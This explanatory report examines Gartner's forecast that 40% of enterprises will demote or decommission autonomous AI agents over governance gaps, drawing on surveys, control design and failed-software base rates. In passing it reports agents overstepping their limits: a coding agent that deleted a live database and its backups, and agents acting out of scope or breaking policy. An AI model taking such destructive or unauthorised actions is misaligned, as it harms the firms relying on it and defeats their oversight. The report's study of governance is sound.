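# Will governance shortfalls make organizations abandon autonomous AI agents?

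## What the forecast says and what would make it true

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that carries out tasks by taking actions in other systems, not only by producing text. For example, a program that reads a customer's complaint, looks up the order, pays the refund and closes the case is an agent, but a chatbot that only drafts a reply is not. The glossary in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes agents by a repeating loop in which they gather context, take an action and observe the outcome. Ordinary software around the model, which engineers call the harness, runs this loop and carries out the actions the model chooses. The agent's "action space" consists of its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with.

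Controlling an agent means deciding beforehand what it may do, monitoring what it does, and being able to stop it and undo any damage. To do this, people set permissions and approve certain actions, software keeps logs and raises alarms, and a named person is responsible for the results. Companies call all of this governance. How much governance an agent needs depends on its authority, and a governance shortfall is the gap between the controls it needs and the controls in place.

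An agent's authority is separate from its ability. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a design choice separate from the agent's capability. They grade it by the user's role, which may be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework from inside a large enterprise, uses one scale for what an agent can do and another for what it is permitted to do. An organization that has lost confidence in an agent can therefore keep the software unchanged and reduce its permissions. Most agents do not have full autonomy anyway, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks.

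Few organizations have run agents long enough to show how they deal with a bad one. They have a much longer history with enterprise systems, the large shared programs that run core work such as finance, stock or payroll. Like agents, these systems reach deep into an organization's data and routines, and when one went wrong after launch, managers had to choose between repairing it, living with it and switching it off. How often they chose each option gives a base rate that a forecast about agents can start from.

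### Gartner's forecast of May 2026

Gartner, which sells research and advice to IT managers, issued its forecast in a press release on May 26, 2026. It predicted that 40% of enterprises "will demote or decommission autonomous AI agents" by 2027 because of governance gaps "identified only after production incidents occur" (Gartner, 2026). A production incident is a failure in a live system that affects customers, data, money or operations.

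Shiva Varma, the Gartner analyst who wrote the underlying report, blames the problem on enterprises either locking down their agents or trusting them fully. Applying the same controls to every agent puts too many on simple agents, which slows work and tempts employees to build their own tools in secret, and too few on more autonomous ones. Varma proposes matching the controls to four levels of autonomy.

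| Level | What the agent may do | What people do | Controls that Gartner recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Observe | Read certain data sources and show results to the user who asked | Read the results | Limits on data access, user authentication, usage logs, basic functional and security tests |
| 2. Advise | Draft recommendations or proposed actions, with no write access to any system | Review every output and carry out the actions themselves | Level 1 controls, plus tests for accuracy and made-up content, quality checks specific to the field, and training in how far to rely on the agent |
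| 3. Act with approval | Write data, send messages or change configurations, once a person agrees | Approve every single action | Strong security testing, approval steps with an audit trail, incident procedures written for agents |
| 4. Act autonomously | Act alone within set guardrails | Review exceptions, logs and overall results | Continuous monitoring, enforced guardrails, quick ways to undo actions, circuit breakers that halt the agent at a threshold, a clear owner |

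"Autonomous" in the forecast presumably means Level 4, and demoting an agent presumably means moving it to Level 3 or lower, though the release defines neither term. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* (2026), a paper from the same month, uses a five-level scale that divides Gartner's Level 4 into two levels. An agent with "bounded" authority can take reversible or low-risk actions on its own, but only an agent at the top level can run high-impact workflows, and only if the enterprise has explicitly accepted the risk. Moving an agent from the top level to the bounded one would therefore be a demotion on that paper's scale but not on Gartner's.

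In the CIO.com article *Many autonomous agents doomed by governance failures* (2026), Varma separates an agent's autonomy from its scope (the breadth of data, systems and permissions it can access) and wants firms to assess each independently. The four levels measure only autonomy. If a firm cuts an agent off from the payroll database but lets it keep acting alone everywhere else, the agent loses authority without changing level. It seems right to count this as a demotion, since the firm has taken back some of what it had delegated, though Gartner might not.

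Moving an agent down to Level 3 may also change little. That level relies on human review, and Varma warns that approvals degrade when people are short of time or tired of approving. If they stop reading the requests, the agent in effect regains its old authority.

### What the wording leaves open

The release gives no method or sample, so it is unclear whether the 40% comes from a survey, a model or the analysts' judgment. Readers have to judge the number by other evidence: comparable past systems, surveys of rollbacks firms have already made, and the record of Gartner's earlier forecasts.

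The forecast also doesn't specify how many agents a firm must demote to count. The CIO.com article describes the failures as derailing autonomous efforts "in part" and forcing enterprises to demote or decommission "some agents", so the most natural reading is that one agent is enough.

The forecast's deadline, "by 2027", can mean before the year begins or before it ends. Under the first meaning, Gartner gave the forecast seven months to come true, and in early December 2026 fewer than four weeks remain. ITPro's *'One-size-fits-all' agent governance sets enterprises up to fail* gave the deadline as "over the next year", which fits neither meaning. Gartner's own usage weakly suggests the end of the year. In August 2025, Gartner (2025) used "by 2026" in the headline of another forecast about agents and "by the end of 2026" in its text. But a list of predictions that Gartner (2025) published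 that October uses both "By 2028" and "By the end of 2026", as if they meant different things. December 31, 2027 is the fairer deadline because it allows 19 months, and so large a change in seven months would have been hard to believe from the start.

A bigger difficulty is that the forecast refers to 40% of all enterprises, and only those with agents can demote or withdraw them. Gartner's *What the 2026 Hype Cycle for Agentic AI Reveals* reports that only 17% of organizations have deployed agents, though more than 60% expect to within two years. At 17% adoption, the forecast would fail even if every adopter demoted or withdrew an agent. At 60% adoption, two-thirds of adopters would have to do so for the forecast to come true.

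An earlier survey found higher adoption but much less autonomy. In May and June 2025, Gartner (2025) surveyed 360 managers of business applications at organizations with at least 250 full-time employees, and 75% were piloting, deploying or had already deployed some form of agent. At that level of adoption, just over half of the adopters would need to roll back for the forecast to come true, but the figure includes pilots, which cannot yet cause a production incident. Only 15% were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, the kind the forecast is about. All these figures are old for such a fast-moving field, and attitudes to autonomy can change within weeks. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that, among firms with autonomous agents, the share that allow or plan live software changes without human review fell from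 75% in July to 56% in August. Still, the survey figures make the forecast hard to meet if it is read literally. Although Gartner did not write this, the forecast would be much easier to believe if it meant 40% of the enterprises that run autonomous agents.

The forecast also specifies a cause. Read strictly, it counts a firm only if an autonomous agent is in live use, an incident occurs, the firm then discovers a gap in its controls that it had not known about, and it demotes or decommissions the agent because of that gap. This excludes firms that find the gap in an audit and act before anything breaks, firms that switch an agent off because it costs too much, and firms that knew nobody was monitoring the agent but kept using it until something broke. In practice, the condition may exclude fewer cases than it seems to, because after almost any incident an investigator can name a control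 that would have prevented it. Firms seldom publish their reasons, so a count of all demotions, whatever the reason, is easier to get, but it will be higher than the number Gartner's forecast describes.

### The other forecast of 40%

People easily confuse the May 2026 forecast with an earlier Gartner forecast. On June 25, 2025, Gartner (2025) predicted that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or poor risk control. In September 2026, *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026), an article about a Gartner talk in the Japanese trade publication DIGITAL X, still focused on the earlier forecast.

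The June forecast counts projects, while the May one counts enterprises, and weak risk controls are only one of the three causes of cancellation in the June forecast. A company that drops a pilot because the software costs more than it saves would count toward the June forecast but not the May one. Anushree Verma, the analyst quoted in the June release, described most agentic projects of the time as early experiments or proofs of concept, driven mostly by hype. Some of them may have contained no agent. Gartner complained of "agent washing", the relabeling of chatbots and older automation as agents, and estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of vendors were genuine. The release includes a poll of 3,412 people who attended a webinar in January 2025, but the question was about investment, not cancellation. Of those who answered, 19% said their organization had invested significantly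 in agentic AI, 42% said it had invested conservatively, 8% reported no investment, and the rest were waiting or unsure.

Cancelling a project before launch also differs from withdrawing a system in live use. When a company cancels a pilot, it loses money and some pride, but work goes on as before because nobody yet depends on the new software. Information systems researchers call the withdrawal of a live system discontinuance. *Intensifying to cease* (Mehrizi, Modol and Nezhad, 2019) uses an earlier definition of the term, "the cessation of the use of an organizational information system", and lists five mechanisms from previous research that keep a live system in use. People who work with the system stop noticing its details. Wide use makes it look legitimate. Users get better at it with practice, the organization fits more of its resources around it, and routines form that are easier to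 follow than to change.

Their evidence comes from four software companies that replaced the old technology under their products. As well as weakening each mechanism, the companies had to strengthen their support for the old system at some stages, so that it would not fail before its successor was ready. Mehrizi and colleagues conclude that discontinuance is a process with several phases rather than a single event. Four vendors with products many years old are a weak basis for predictions about agents that have been running for months. But the phases matter for Gartner's deadline, because a firm could begin to withdraw an agent in the summer of 2027 and still be using it, for fewer and fewer tasks, in January 2028.

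### From repair to abandonment

Suppose an agent that pays suppliers' invoices sends money to a fraudster. The mildest response is repair, in which the firm adds the missing check, perhaps a call to any supplier whose bank details have changed, and lets the agent go on paying invoices alone. A stronger response is to demote the agent, so that it prepares each payment but a person releases it. The firm could instead pause the agent, switching it off but intending to bring it back. Decommissioning means switching off this agent for good, though another may replace it the following week. The strongest response is abandonment, in which the firm stops using agents to pay invoices and plans no replacement.

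Rollback is any withdrawal of a live agent's authority, including demotion, pause and decommissioning. Gartner's forecast names only demotion and decommissioning. A survey that asks about "pausing or stopping" agents will therefore include cases the forecast leaves out, in which an agent is paused and then returned to its old level of authority.

Much of the press coverage made the forecast sound more severe than it was. CIO Dive dropped the word "demote" and reported that 40% of companies would decommission agents. TechRadar's *Lack of AI governance could force 40% of enterprises to roll back* had a milder headline but said that as many as two in five enterprises would have to decommission their agents. Greenberg's *Governance Failures Will Drive AI Agent Abandonment* quoted Gartner's sentence correctly, but its headline predicted abandonment, which Gartner does not expect. On April 2, 2026,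 less than two months before the forecast about demotion, Gartner (2026) predicted that by 2028 over half of all enterprises would stop paying for AI that merely assists and would favor platforms that commit to results, with people supervising systems that execute work on their behalf. Both predictions can come true only if most rollbacks are partial or temporary, or if firms replace the old agents with new ones.

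A firm can respond to a governance shortfall in three broad ways. It can repair the shortfall by adding controls until they match the agent's authority, roll back the agent's authority until it matches the controls, or accept the risk and keep running the agent with a known gap, whether by explicit decision or by habit. Risk acceptance is not necessarily negligent. *Designing Intelligent Enterprise Agents* makes formal acceptance of risk one of the conditions for granting the highest level of authority. Acceptance by habit is harder to observe because it leaves no record of a decision.

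The remaining response, shadow use, comes from staff rather than managers. Employees use agents for work without the organization's knowledge or approval, and a rollback can cause this. Max Goss, another Gartner analyst, warned in a release of April 28, 2026, that employees who cannot do their work with the approved tools will probably go around the controls, at far greater risk. In the same release, Gartner (2026) said that blocking or restricting agents is not a long-term solution. One firm can show all three responses at once. For example, it demotes the invoice agent, some accountants use agents on their personal accounts to keep up with the work, and the sales department's agent, which has the same gap, keeps running because it has not yet caused trouble.

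### Counting firms, agents or work

The headline of The Register's *4 in 10 AI agents headed for demotion or the rubbish bin* refers to 40% of agents, but its opening text, like Gartner's forecast, refers to 40% of organizations. These percentages can differ widely. Suppose 100 firms run 50 agents each, and 40 of the firms demote one agent each. Gartner's forecast has then come true, because 40% of firms have rolled back an agent, but only 0.8% of the 5,000 agents have lost any authority. Now suppose instead that 10 firms decommission all their agents and the other 90 do nothing. The forecast is then far off, because only 10% of firms have rolled back an agent, even though 500 agents are affected instead of 40.

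The number of firms that demote at least one agent also rises with the number of agents per firm, even if agents become no less trustworthy. If each agent has a probability *p* of demotion over the period, and the cases are independent, a firm with *n* agents demotes at least one with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 1%, a firm with 15 agents has a 14% chance of counting toward the forecast, a firm with 50 agents about 40%, and a firm with 500 more than 99%. The true figures would be lower, because agents within a firm share platforms, controls and managers, so their demotions tend to cluster. But in the April 28 release Gartner predicted that an average Fortune 500 company would have over 150,000 agents in use by 2028, up from fewer than 15 in 2025. If anything like that happens, nearly every large company will soon have demoted at least one agent, and a forecast of 40%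 will look too low for reasons that have little to do with governance.

A third possible unit is the share of delegated work (all the work done by agents) that a rollback affects. If the 5,000 agents in the example do equal amounts of work, demoting 40 of them affects 0.8% of it. But firms give some agents far more to do than others, and an agent with a heavy load has more chances to cause an incident. If each of the 40 demoted agents did half of its firm's delegated work, and the firms were of equal size, the demotions would affect 20% of the total. Even then, the work would not have gone back to people. A demoted agent still prepares the payments, so the firm loses only speed and some of the saving in labor. If a firm decommissions an agent without replacing it, people have to take back the whole job. The share of work is the hardest of the three units to measure, because firms would first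 have to agree on whether to count tasks, hours or money, but it comes closest to measuring how much an economy's use of agents grows or shrinks.

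## Measuring how far agents have outrun their controls

Gartner's forecast assumes that many firms have given agents more authority than their controls can support. Measuring that shortfall requires a list of the controls an agent needs. An agent that acts in live systems needs an entry in the firm's inventory, a named owner, its own identity, limited permissions, logs, monitoring, and a way to stop it and undo its actions.

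### What goes wrong without each control

The inventory comes first because a firm can apply the other controls only to agents it knows about. Oswal and Cadeddu (2026) point out in *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* that identity and permission checks, and the records of those checks, begin only when an agent contacts the control system, which an unregistered agent never does. Both work at Aurite AI, which is piloting such a system, and they offer design reasons rather than measured results. In an interview for Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026), one AI leader described finding that the organization had no clear list of the AI tools and models it was running, because teams had built them without central tracking.

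If nobody owns an agent, nobody has the job of reviewing it, answering for its mistakes or retiring it. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026) describes financial firms where the product team owns the model, engineering owns the infrastructure and compliance owns the policy. When someone challenges one of the agent's decisions, none of the three teams can reconstruct who authorized it.

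An agent also needs its own account or credential. If it uses an employee's, every log records its actions as that employee's, and the firm cannot revoke the agent's access without locking out the employee. Among 37 surveyed companies that enforce permissions for agents, 22 still had agents sharing credentials, according to a VentureBeat article that Plumb links to.

Permissions limit how much damage an agent can do, but only if they are specific enough. As Oswal and Cadeddu note, a network rule that lets an agent reach the payments system doesn't restrict which payments it makes. The limits have to cover amounts and recipients too. In April 2026, according to Mills's *75% of Businesses Report AI Failures, Breaches, and Bias* (2026), a coding agent deleted a live database and all its backups in nine seconds. No human supervisor could have reacted in time, but if the agent had lacked permission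 to delete backups, the firm would still have had them to restore from. Mills also cites an IBM finding that 92% of AI-related breaches involved organizations without basic access controls, but this proves little without knowing how many organizations that escaped a breach also lacked them.

Logs let investigators work out afterwards what an agent did and whom it affected. Monitoring means a person or program checks the agent's behavior soon enough to intervene. A firm with logs but no monitoring may learn of a fault from its customers, but it can still trace the fault, whereas a firm with neither has to guess which records are wrong.

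To stop an agent, an operator needs a switch that takes effect on the agent's next action. In Oswal and Cadeddu's design, the software checks the switch before authorizing each action, so the operator does not have to wait for the agent's credentials to expire. But stopping an agent does not undo what it has already done. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) gives results from 804 senior executives at organizations with annual revenue of at least $500 million, all with agents in live use. Only 30% had robust, fully tested ways to reverse an agent's harmful actions, and 43% had recovery processes that left out some agents or some types of incident. Rubrik, which supported the research, sells software for undoing agents' mistakes. Some actions, such as sending a confidential file to a stranger, cannot be undone, so the firm has to prevent them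 through permissions or prior approval.

### Why the shortfall grows

Anyone who can call a model over the internet can create an agent, and some agents last for only one task. A firm can require a person to register each agent first, but Oswal and Cadeddu expect people to skip registration or, if it becomes a bottleneck, to run their agents outside the controls. In the Economist Enterprise survey, 90% of executives said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them.

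Agents also tend to start with too much authority. An employee who connects an agent to a work account gives it access to everything that account can reach, including folders and systems the employee has forgotten. The agent's authority then grows gradually. Joshi and colleagues describe agents that began as cautious aids to human decisions and gained the authority of a high-risk system as limits were relaxed in small steps. No single decision gave them that authority, and the firm still governed them as pilots.

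Old test results also become less useful. Approving a conventional automation program amounts to approving its behavior, because the program follows fixed steps. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) argue in *The CASE Framework* that this does not hold for agents, whose behavior depends on their inputs, their memory and the other agents they work with. The firm or its supplier may also change the model an agent runs on, in which case earlier test results describe a different system. In *Rein in AI agents and retest when models change, IT leaders warn* (Murphy, 2026), IT leaders name changing models among their main AI challenges for 2027.

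Even a recent test can miss failures that later reach customers. In August 2026, VentureBeat's research arm surveyed 140 VentureBeat readers and panel members. Plumb reports that, among respondents whose organizations evaluate AI before deployment, 61% reported at least one case in the previous 12 months in which an agent or another feature built on a language model passed internal testing and then caused a customer-facing failure. Respondents chose to take part, so they may not represent enterprises in general. The figure also counts organizations rather than agents, so an organization with one failure among 200 agents counts the same as one whose agents fail every week. The survey shows that passing a test is weak assurance, but it does not measure how often tested agents fail.

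A backlog of unreviewed agents can build up quickly. Suppose a firm has 100 agents and enough reviewers to check 100 a year. The number of agents doubles every six months, while review capacity grows by 50% a year. After a year the firm has 400 agents and can review 150, so 62.5% go unreviewed. After two years it has 1,600 agents and can review 225, so 86% go unreviewed. The unreviewed share after *t* years is 1 − (1.5/4)<sup>*t*</sup>, which approaches 100% as long as the number of agents grows faster than review capacity.

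These growth rates are invented, and the result depends heavily on them. If the number of agents doubled only once a year, a quarter of them would be unreviewed after the first year. A head count can also overstate the danger. If only 100 of the 400 agents can act alone, the firm can review them all and give the rest a lighter check. But if the firm replaces the model that all 400 agents run on, even the finished reviews are out of date. At 150 a year, redoing them would take more than two and a half years.

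Firms expect to do more reviewing. *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports research by the governance software company OneTrust that found both risk workloads and budgets rising. But respondents to VentureBeat's August survey most often expected their reliability investment to grow most in human review (30%, against 21% for automated evaluation), which is probably the hardest to expand as fast as software. Banks also have little outside guidance. Joshi and colleagues note that US regulators left generative and agentic AI out of their April 2026 model-risk guidance but still hold each bank responsible for governing it.

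### What firms report about their own controls

Deloitte's annual survey reported that 21% of companies have a mature model for governing autonomous agents. In August and September 2025, Deloitte questioned 3,235 leaders in 24 countries, from directors to top executives, at organizations that already used AI daily. Deloitte sells advice on AI, so it has some interest in finding that companies need help.

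Some of the other 79% may not have a shortfall, because a company with hardly any agents can lack a mature governance model without being in danger. Only 23% of the companies surveyed were using agents even moderately at the time, and the survey predates most of the agents now at work. A later Deloitte article describes what the remaining companies lack, such as clear limits on what agents may decide alone, real-time monitoring and full audit trails, but gives no separate figure for each.

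The bigger weakness is that the companies rated themselves. Every respondent was directly involved in their company's AI work, and "mature" can mean a written policy to one person and a tested off switch to another. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026) shows how unreliable such ratings can be. The alliance, an industry nonprofit, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026, according to The Paypers. While 68% were highly confident that they could see their agents, 82% had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year. If both percentages refer to the whole sample, at least half the respondents belong to both groups.

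Confidence does not show how many agents a firm has yet to find. The confident half could still be defended, since a firm that searches for unknown agents will find more of them and may feel surer as a result. Token Security, which commissioned the survey, sells tools for finding and managing agents. Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) also reports a divide between executives' confidence in agents and how employees use them, and Okta sells identity software.

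Telukunta and colleagues rated 35 publicly documented deployments from the outside, using a five-level maturity scale, and placed all 35 in the lowest band. Companies can't inflate their own scores this way, but they rarely publish details of their controls, so an outsider may score a private control as missing. The researchers also designed the scale themselves. Companies probably rate themselves too high, and outsiders working from public documents probably rate them too low, so the true figure could be anywhere between zero and 21%.

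### What firms report about incidents

Surveys can measure events instead of maturity. In 2026, Harris Poll questioned 685 chief information officers (CIOs) in eight countries for the software company Dataiku. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) reports that 53% of the UK respondents had seen an agent break company policy in a way that affected the business or its customers, compared with 31% worldwide. Only 49% of the UK group could provide an audit trail of an agent's actions, and 68% said it would take more than 24 hours to detect a malicious agent. 87% called the rapid spread of custom agents a direct challenge.

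The UK group was probably small. An earlier Harris Poll survey for Dataiku covered 600 CIOs, apparently including only 75 from the UK, according to MSP Channel's *UK CIOs grapple with AI Agent control*. With 75 respondents, the margin of error on 53% would be about plus or minus 11 percentage points. The difference from the worldwide figure would still be too large to attribute to chance, but British firms may simply notice or admit more problems rather than control their agents worse. Dataiku has a commercial interest here too. LeMagIT's *Agent Management* (2026) reports that in September it was preparing to release a suite of tools for governing AI.

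Other surveys give very different rates. Kelly (2026), in *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”*, reports on research by the software company ServiceNow published less than a month after the Dataiku results. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 65% of organizations had had an agent-related incident in the past year, and Economist Enterprise found that 98% had had a disruptive one at some point. Economist Enterprise surveyed only large organizations with live agents, which explains part of the difference, but the surveys also count different events. Respondents may also disagree about whether an agent opening the wrong folder is a security incident.

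Definitions affect the count of adopters in the same way. IDC (2026), a market research firm, found in July that 95% of enterprises had at least one company-funded workflow with an agent in live use, while Gartner reported that only 17% of organizations had deployed agents. If IDC's figure is right, the forecast would come true if only about 42% of adopters rolled back. But many of the workflows IDC counted may contain no agent that acts alone.

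### From shortfall to rollback

A governance shortfall leads to the outcome Gartner predicts only if it causes an incident, the firm detects the incident, someone attributes it to weak governance, and the firm responds by demoting or decommissioning the agent. For a firm with a shortfall, the probability that all four steps happen is the product of their probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps. If each were 80%, the product would be 41%. If detection alone fell to 50%, it would be 26%.

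The chain can break at the start because many lapses do no harm and so are not production incidents. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey by the research firm EMA. In that survey, only 29% said the out-of-scope behavior had had a measurable impact on the organization, according to DSG, which credits the data to Cequence.

Detection can fail because nobody is watching when an agent acts. In the Cloud Security Alliance survey, 59% of organizations monitored their agents mostly at intervals. If the agent was also using an employee's credentials, the firm may notice the damage but blame the employee.

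Attributing a failure to its cause is harder still. Fewer than half of businesses have a formal process for managing AI incidents, according to a study by the standards body BSI that Mills cites. Telukunta and colleagues classified 82% of documented agent failures as involving more than one layer of the system, such as a single agent's error that spreads through other agents and past a human supervisor. When a failure has several causes, a firm can blame the model or its supplier and leave its own controls unchanged. *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports a survey by the communications company Sinch in which an inability to diagnose the fault triggered 16% of rollbacks. Those firms withdrew an agent without establishing that weak governance was the cause, although the missing diagnosis could itself count as a governance failure.

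Even a firm that blames its controls for an incident can repair them or accept the risk. Other firms act before any incident. In a Dataiku (2026) survey published in February, 85% of CIOs said gaps in traceability or explainability had already delayed or stopped AI projects before production. Each stopped project means one fewer agent that might later cause an incident.

Firms need monitoring, logs and a named owner to detect and attribute incidents, and those with the largest shortfalls lack these controls. Such firms probably have more incidents but recognize fewer of them. Rollbacks may therefore be most common where controls are good enough to expose a problem, and a low rollback rate could mean either that agents are well governed or that firms aren't monitoring them.

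### Better measures

A firm could replace its maturity rating with four quantities that an auditor can check.

| Measure | How to obtain it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of agents inventoried | Divide the number of live agents on the firm's list by the number that exist, estimated from searches of code, running software and issued credentials | Agents that every search misses make the share look too high |
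| Log coverage | Take a sample of agents' actions from the systems they changed, and count how many appear in the logs under the right agent's identity | Actions under borrowed credentials may never enter the sample |
| Time to detect | Plant harmless faults and time how long staff or software take to raise an alarm | Real incidents alone give too short a time, because those never detected drop out of the average |
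| Time to stop | Order a halt without warning and time how long the agent goes on acting | A drill on one well-run agent may not represent the rest |

The first measure needs an estimate of agents nobody has found, which could come from a method ecologists use to count animals. Suppose a search of code finds 80 live agents, a search of credentials finds 60, and 40 appear in both. The credential search found half of the agents in the code search, so if the two searches are independent, it found about half of all agents, which puts the total at about 120. The searches together found 100, which leaves about 20 undiscovered. If the firm's official list contains 72 of the 120, its coverage is 60%. In practice, an agent that is easy to find one way is often easy to find another, so the true total is probably higher.

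All four measures should give more weight to agents with more authority, since a missing payroll agent matters more than a missing note-taker. Knowing how long it takes to stop an agent is also of little use unless the firm knows how quickly that agent could do serious harm. A firm that can halt any agent within a minute is well protected against one that sends a few wrong invoices an hour, but not against one that can delete a database in nine seconds.

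## Taking a base rate from failed enterprise systems

Firms have decades of experience with failed enterprise systems. Forecasters can apply that experience to agents through reference-class forecasting, which means predicting a new case from what happened in similar past cases.

### How reference-class forecasting works

People usually forecast a project from its own details, by listing the tasks, estimating each one and adding up the estimates. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (2013) recounts how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo traced the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate a project's time and costs, to this "inside view". The remedy is an "outside view", which sets the details aside at first and looks at how similar projects turned out. According to *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017), even a computer simulation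 that gives a range of outcomes is still based on the inside view and tends to underestimate.

The method has three steps: choose a class of similar past cases, find out how their outcomes were distributed, and place the new case in that distribution. Suppose a city plans to replace its finance system for £20 million, and one in ten comparable systems cost more than twice the estimate. The city should assume a 10% chance of spending more than £40 million, even if nobody can yet say what would go wrong. This assumes the new project is no more or less likely to overrun than the past ones. A forecaster who knows of a difference that matters can adjust the estimate afterwards.

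Most of the difficulty is in choosing the reference class. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes this choice as part art and part science, and the search for past projects with valid data as the slowest part of the work. A class limited to close matches may contain hardly any cases, and broadening it adds many that only loosely resemble the new one.

The ideal reference class for Gartner's forecast would be systems in live use that did core work and then failed in a way that caused real damage. The base rate would be the share of those systems whose owners cut back their role or switched them off within the 19 months the forecast allows. None of the well-known statistics on software failure uses this class, so a forecaster has to start from a similar one.

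### How often firms cancel software projects

The most quoted failure rate comes from *CHAOS* (1995), a survey by the US research firm Standish Group. It covered 365 IT executives, whose answers represented 8,380 applications. They reported canceling 31.1% of projects. Another 52.7% went into operation late, over budget or with features missing, and 16.2% arrived on time, on budget and complete. Medium-sized companies canceled the largest share (37.1%), followed by large ones (29.5%) and small ones (21.6%). In a focus group, a vice president at a pharmaceutical company expected 40% of its 500 projects to be canceled that year.

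Critics have concentrated on another number from the same survey, an average cost overrun of 189%. Jørgensen and Moløkken found in *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?* that Standish Group had described this number in three incompatible ways: as an overrun of 189%, as a total cost of 189% of the estimate (an overrun of 89%), and as an average that included canceled projects. Three peer-reviewed surveys from 1984 to 1992 found average overruns of 33% or 34%.

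The two researchers asked Standish Group how it had chosen its projects. It replied that telling them would be like giving away its business. But they found a clue in a later edition of the report, where Standish described mailing and calling executives and "asking them to share failure stories".

This probably inflated the 31% cancellation rate too, although Jørgensen and Moløkken did not examine that figure. An executive who is asked for failure stories will think of a canceled project sooner than a routine success. If respondents were twice as likely to report a canceled project as any other, a true rate of 18% would have produced the 31%. Nobody outside Standish Group can say how strong the effect was.

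Standish Group later reported a lower failure rate. *The CHAOS Manifesto* (2011) put it at 21% of projects in 2010, even though "failed" now also covered systems that were delivered but never used, so cancellations alone can't have exceeded 21%. The decline may reflect better project management or better sampling by Standish Group. Jørgensen and Moløkken suspected the sampling, because the reported average overrun had also fallen from 142% to 69% between the 1996 and 1998 surveys, and a whole industry is unlikely to improve that much in two years.

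### Why an average overrun misleads

Better data exist on costs. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) uses records of 5,392 IT projects that finished between 2002 and 2014. About half came from US government agencies through freedom of information requests. The rest came from 29 of the 367 firms approached, some of them consultancies with many clients. Firms that track their costs and are willing to share them probably run projects better than most, so actual overruns may be worse than the data suggest.

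For the 4,677 projects with usable cost data, the average cost was 1.8 times the estimate. But the median was 1.0, so the typical project cost about as much as estimated. Projects to install enterprise resource planning (ERP) software, the closest match to the systems discussed here, had a median of 0.9 and an average of 1.3. A few enormous overruns pulled the averages up. The worst was a minor workflow job budgeted at $1,500 that cost $425,000.

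Costs above twice the estimate follow a power law, in which extreme values are rare but far more common than on a bell curve. In the fitted distribution, the share of the 495 projects in this range that cost more than *x* times the estimate is (*x*/2)<sup>−1.3</sup>, which gives 41% for four times the estimate and 5% for twenty times.

The formula also shows why the average overrun is unreliable. In this group of projects, the median cost is 3.4 times the estimate, but the mean is 8.7 times. The researchers put the uncertainty in the exponent at about 0.2. Lowering the exponent from 1.3 to 1.1 raises the median only to 3.8 but the mean to 22. The average of any real sample therefore depends mostly on whether it includes an extreme overrun. The usual margins of error don't help, because the variance of the fitted distribution is undefined.

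The researchers suggest that extreme overruns occur because the parts of an IT system depend on one another, so a fault in one part causes faults in others. Their computer simulation of this process produced a distribution of overruns with the same general shape, though other processes might too.

Gartner's forecast counts enterprises, so one giant failure adds only one to the total. The largest failures still distort the forecast, because nearly all the software disasters people remember are extreme cases, and their owners may have reacted differently from firms with ordinary failures. Flyvbjerg and colleagues can't supply the missing rate of withdrawal because they left out terminated projects, whose final costs organizations seldom track. They did find that overruns stayed about the same size over the 13 years, which is some evidence that old figures of this kind do not go out of date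 quickly.

### Why firms abandon projects

Gartner expects firms to withdraw agents because of weak governance, which is more an organizational fault than a software one. Research on abandoned projects gives this some support. Ewusi-Mensah and Przasnyski surveyed companies about why they had abandoned projects in *On Information Systems Project Abandonment* (1991). Cost overruns, delays and inadequate technology contributed, but behavioral, political and organizational issues dominated most companies' decisions.

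Three years later, in *Factors Contributing to the Abandonment of Information Systems Development Projects*, Ewusi-Mensah and Przasnyski (1994) found that organizational issues, from the involvement of senior managers to the participation of users, also influenced the economic and technical ones. This makes organizational causes hard to separate from the others. Ewusi-Mensah (1997), in *Critical Issues in Abandoned Information Systems Development Projects*, describes an electronics distributor whose project team lacked the skills to build a new system. This was partly a management problem, because managers had hired people whose experience was mostly in maintaining old systems. Managers had also never agreed on goals and had held no review meetings. The company canceled the project after more than two years but later started again with new staff, so a cancellation does not always amount to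 abandonment in the sense used for agents.

The executives in the Standish Group survey also ranked technology low among the reasons for cancellations. They most often cited incomplete requirements (13.1% of responses) and lack of user involvement (12.4%), while "technology illiteracy" got 4.3%. IT executives have a motive to blame vague requests and absent users rather than their own departments, so the ranking may be biased. The academic surveys are more persuasive, but they too rely on what companies said afterward.

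Organizational causes can also keep a failing system in use, such as when managers want to protect their reputations or their departments' budgets. Researchers call this pattern escalation of commitment.

### Confirm, Lidl and Birmingham

In 1988 Hilton, Marriott, Budget Rent-A-Car and a subsidiary of American Airlines formed a consortium to build Confirm, a shared reservation system for hotels and rental cars. The estimated cost that April was $55.7 million, with completion due in June 1992. By September 1989 the estimate had reached $72.6 million. The project ended in July 1992, after three and a half years and $125 million by Ewusi-Mensah's account, or $165 million by Standish Group's.

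The developers had failed to connect the central reservation system to the software for analyzing its data, and the database could not recover from a crash. The clients' teams met the developers only once a month. The head of the airline's parent company accused Confirm's managers of deliberately hiding technical problems. The partners then sued one another. Confirm had never gone live, so no hotel had to change how it took bookings.

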